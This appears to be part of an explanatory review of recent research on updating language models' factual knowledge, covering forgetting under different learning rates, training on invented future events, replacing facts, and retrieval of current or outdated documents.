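Guessing could produce much of the same pattern. If a model guesses on every true-or-false question and then guesses again after training, on average 25% of its answers will change from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong, though it has learned and forgotten nothing. Higher learning rates change a model more, so they probably change more of its guesses. The counts therefore don't measure how many facts a model learned and forgot.

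### Added facts and replaced facts

The study sorts questions only by date, so it doesn't separate facts that replace older ones, such as the name of a new prime minister, from facts that only add information, such as the result of a 2025 football final. A model could improve on questions about added facts while still giving outdated answers about replaced ones.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from learning facts. Only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the 6-billion-token corpus, though other pages may have covered the same events. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions about pages published after the last crawl, and five of the six models improved on these too. The average gain across all six was 0.028, about two-thirds of the gain on the main set of newer events.

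An experiment by Öncel and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on crawls from three half-year periods, one after another, and tested it after each.

| Events | Original model | After crawls from early 2024 | After late 2024 | After early 2025 | One run on all the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
| Early 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
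| Late 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.554 |
| Early 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.591 |

Three updates in a row did about as well as one long run, and the model did no worse on the oldest events than before. But training on crawls from early 2024 raised the score by 0.024 on events from that period and by 0.059 on events from a year later. The crawls can't have covered those later events, so the model must have improved on them in some other way, perhaps by learning useful background or getting better at this kind of question.

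Repeating the text made little difference. Gemma averaged 0.51 after one pass through the 6 billion tokens and 0.52 after seven. Model size may have helped. On newer events, the larger OLMo 2 model gained 0.09 and the smaller one 0.05, while the larger Llama 3.2 model gained 0.04 and the smaller one lost 0.01. However, the smaller models also had more pretraining per parameter. Öncel and colleagues suspect this makes a model harder to update, but they could not establish it with only six models.

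### Forgetting at equal training loss

A model trained at a higher learning rate changes more, so it might forget more simply because it has learned more of the new text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tested this in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* by comparing models at the same training loss. They fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's collection of assistant conversations, at a range of constant learning rates, and measured general ability on six other tasks. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher rates had lost more general ability.

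Their explanation is that longer steps lower the loss less per unit of length, but cause about the same drift in the model's internal representations per unit. In an invented example, a step of length α lowers the loss by α − α² and causes a drift of α. Eight steps of length 0.1 lower the loss by 0.72 in total, and so do three steps of length 0.4. If the drifts simply add up, the short steps cause a total drift of 0.8 and the long ones 1.2.

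Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest fine-tuning rate that still gives good results on the new task. However, they measured general abilities, not whether a model kept or replaced particular facts. A rate can also be too low for updating facts, as Gemma's results at 0.000001 show.

### Why a low final rate in pretraining leads to more forgetting later

The learning rate during pretraining has the opposite effect on later forgetting. It works through sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards when the parameters move away from a low point. Suppose the loss is ½hθ² for a single parameter θ, where h is the sharpness. One gradient step then gives

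$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta h)\,\theta$$

The parameter moves closer to the minimum at zero only if the curvature h is less than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With a larger h, each step overshoots by more than the last. A high learning rate therefore keeps a model out of sharp regions, and cutting the rate to a tenth raises the limit on h tenfold. This limit is less exact for language models because their optimisers rescale each step.

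To estimate sharpness, Rofin and colleagues added small random changes to the parameters of saved checkpoints and measured how much the predictions changed. Sharpness rose during pretraining in all five models they tested. Two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run. Their sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints, forgetting also jumped at that point in pretraining.

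The researchers don't claim to have proved that the falling learning rate was the cause. Developers sometimes also change the training text near the end of pretraining, as they did for OLMo 2, and that could contribute. If the explanation is right, a low final learning rate protects what a model has learned only until someone trains it further. Further training may then overwrite a finished model's old facts more easily, but with a greater risk of overwriting everything else it knows.

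### Training on invented future events

Real news is a poor test of updating a model's knowledge, because newer models may already have trained on it. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. A language model wrote 210 news articles and about 28,000 training questions for 542 facts about these events. Each question came with a preferred answer and a rejected one, which could be outdated, made up or an unnecessary refusal.

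After training on this material and an equal amount of general data, three models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters answered 65% to 79% of the test questions correctly. Two methods that put the new facts in the prompt averaged 54% to 63%, depending on the model. The trained models did much better on questions about the consequences of an event, but worse on simple questions about one fact, where the prompting methods scored 91%. Most of that shortfall involved exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Giving the trained models ten relevant facts with each question removed the shortfall.

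Zheng and colleagues chose future events partly to avoid contradicting facts the models had already been trained on, so their main experiment mostly tests adding facts. They tested replacement separately by training Llama 3.1 8B on 100 false statements that contradict true facts. One of these statements was that the United Kingdom is part of Oceania.

| Training data | Replaced facts | New questions affected by the replacements | Questions that should not change |
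|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of fact below | 1% | 2% | 54% |
| Replacements only | 73% | 76% | 10% |
| Unchanged facts only | 1% | 3% | 59% |
| Both | 85% | 77% | 52% |

Training only on the replacement facts ruined the model's answers to similar questions about facts that had not changed. Adding examples of unchanged facts prevented nearly all of this damage and also improved the model's answers about the replaced facts.

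Outdated facts that appear often in training data may be especially hard to replace. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on false replacements for facts that appear on many Wikipedia pages, it answered only 18% of questions about related facts correctly. They give no matching figure for rare facts. A false replacement also contradicts many other facts, whereas a real update, such as a new head coach, contradicts very few.

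Training on real changes can cause similar damage. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) continued training Gemma 2 9B on 5,324 facts whose answers changed between 2001 and 2023, such as a team's head coach. When tested on other changing facts that were not in the training text, the model got wrong about a quarter of the past years' answers it had originally got right. Its accuracy on facts from other sources did not fall. So a model trained on newer answers may forget who held a post in 2010, unless the training text includes that history.

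### Facts that a model partly knows

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, studied why some facts take longer to learn than others. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 20 passes on 800 medical terms and their catalogue codes, such as "ataxia" and HP:0001251. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the fact as partly known if at least one was right. This test misses some weak knowledge, since a model that gives the right code 2% of the time will fail it about a third of the time.

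The model learned partly known facts after an average of 2.9 passes and the others after 11.4. At any point in training, the model was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a given remaining fact next if that fact was partly known, after adjusting for how often the term and code appear in medical literature (the paper's table gives 2.72). A higher starting probability would explain this, because the right code would need a smaller increase to become the most likely answer.

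By this account, a change that a few pages mentioned before the cutoff should be easier to teach than one that happened afterwards. However, a catalogue code has no earlier version to compete with, whereas an updated fact competes with the old answer, which would have the same advantage if the model partly knew it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also used a single learning rate, so their results don't show how the rate affects the advantage of partial knowledge.

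The same loss of untrained facts occurred in a second set of codes, for terms used to describe genes. The model gave 43 of these codes correctly before fine-tuning and got 24 of them wrong at some point during it. It lost facts included in the training at about a tenth of the rate of facts left out.

### Giving the model a current document

Continued pretraining and fine-tuning change what a model stores, but they don't necessarily erase the old fact. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, the new answer became more likely while the old one remained in the parameters. In retrieval, a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval and adding a date to the question change only the model's output, so without the documents or the date, the model gives its earlier answer again.

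Vladika and colleagues tried a simple form of retrieval on their 512 changed medical questions. For each question, they added the abstract of the first search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers. The table shows F1 against the new verdicts, as a percentage.

| Model | Without the abstract | With the abstract | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 39.8 | 8.7 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.7 | 39.6 | 5.9 |
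| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.1 | 38.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.0 | 42.2 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 32.2 | 35.4 | 3.2 |

The abstracts raised average recall across the five models from 35.0% to 41.4%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, but the models still got most of the verdicts wrong. The first search result was not always the latest review and may not have answered the question.

Retrieval can help a model even when it returns text the model has already trained on. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and let them search either text they had trained on or text they had not. In the models with at least 728 million parameters, searching the training text gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of searching the other text, measured by the probability of the right answer. Much of the benefit therefore came from making information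 from training easier to use. This suggests that retrieval could also help a model that has stored a new fact but tends to give the old one, although the study didn't test facts that had changed.

### When the document is outdated

Retrieval can also make a model give an outdated answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed and colleagues tested models on 317 reversed recommendations in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. When a model answered a question correctly by itself, they gave it one document supporting the old answer. With no instruction to trust the document, Llama 3.1 8B changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Qwen 2.5 7B changed 37%.

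When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, these figures rose to 66% and 75%. With this instruction, the rate for four open models ranged from 17% in software to 91% in medicine, and larger models did not do consistently better. These figures partly measure how well the models follow instructions. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after getting one outdated document. When the document was current, the four open models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials.

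Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with two different question dates, one from when its advice still applied and one from after the advice had been replaced. The models' answers changed only slightly. But when the prompt gave the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. In the ferry example, a model might still send a traveller to Pier 4 if the timetable is marked "2019", but probably not if it is marked "valid until 31 December 2021".

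A search program can also rank newer documents higher before passing them to the model. In tests with one current document and two outdated ones, the share of correct answers that were overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the ranking used accurate dates. The ranking made little difference when the dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top.
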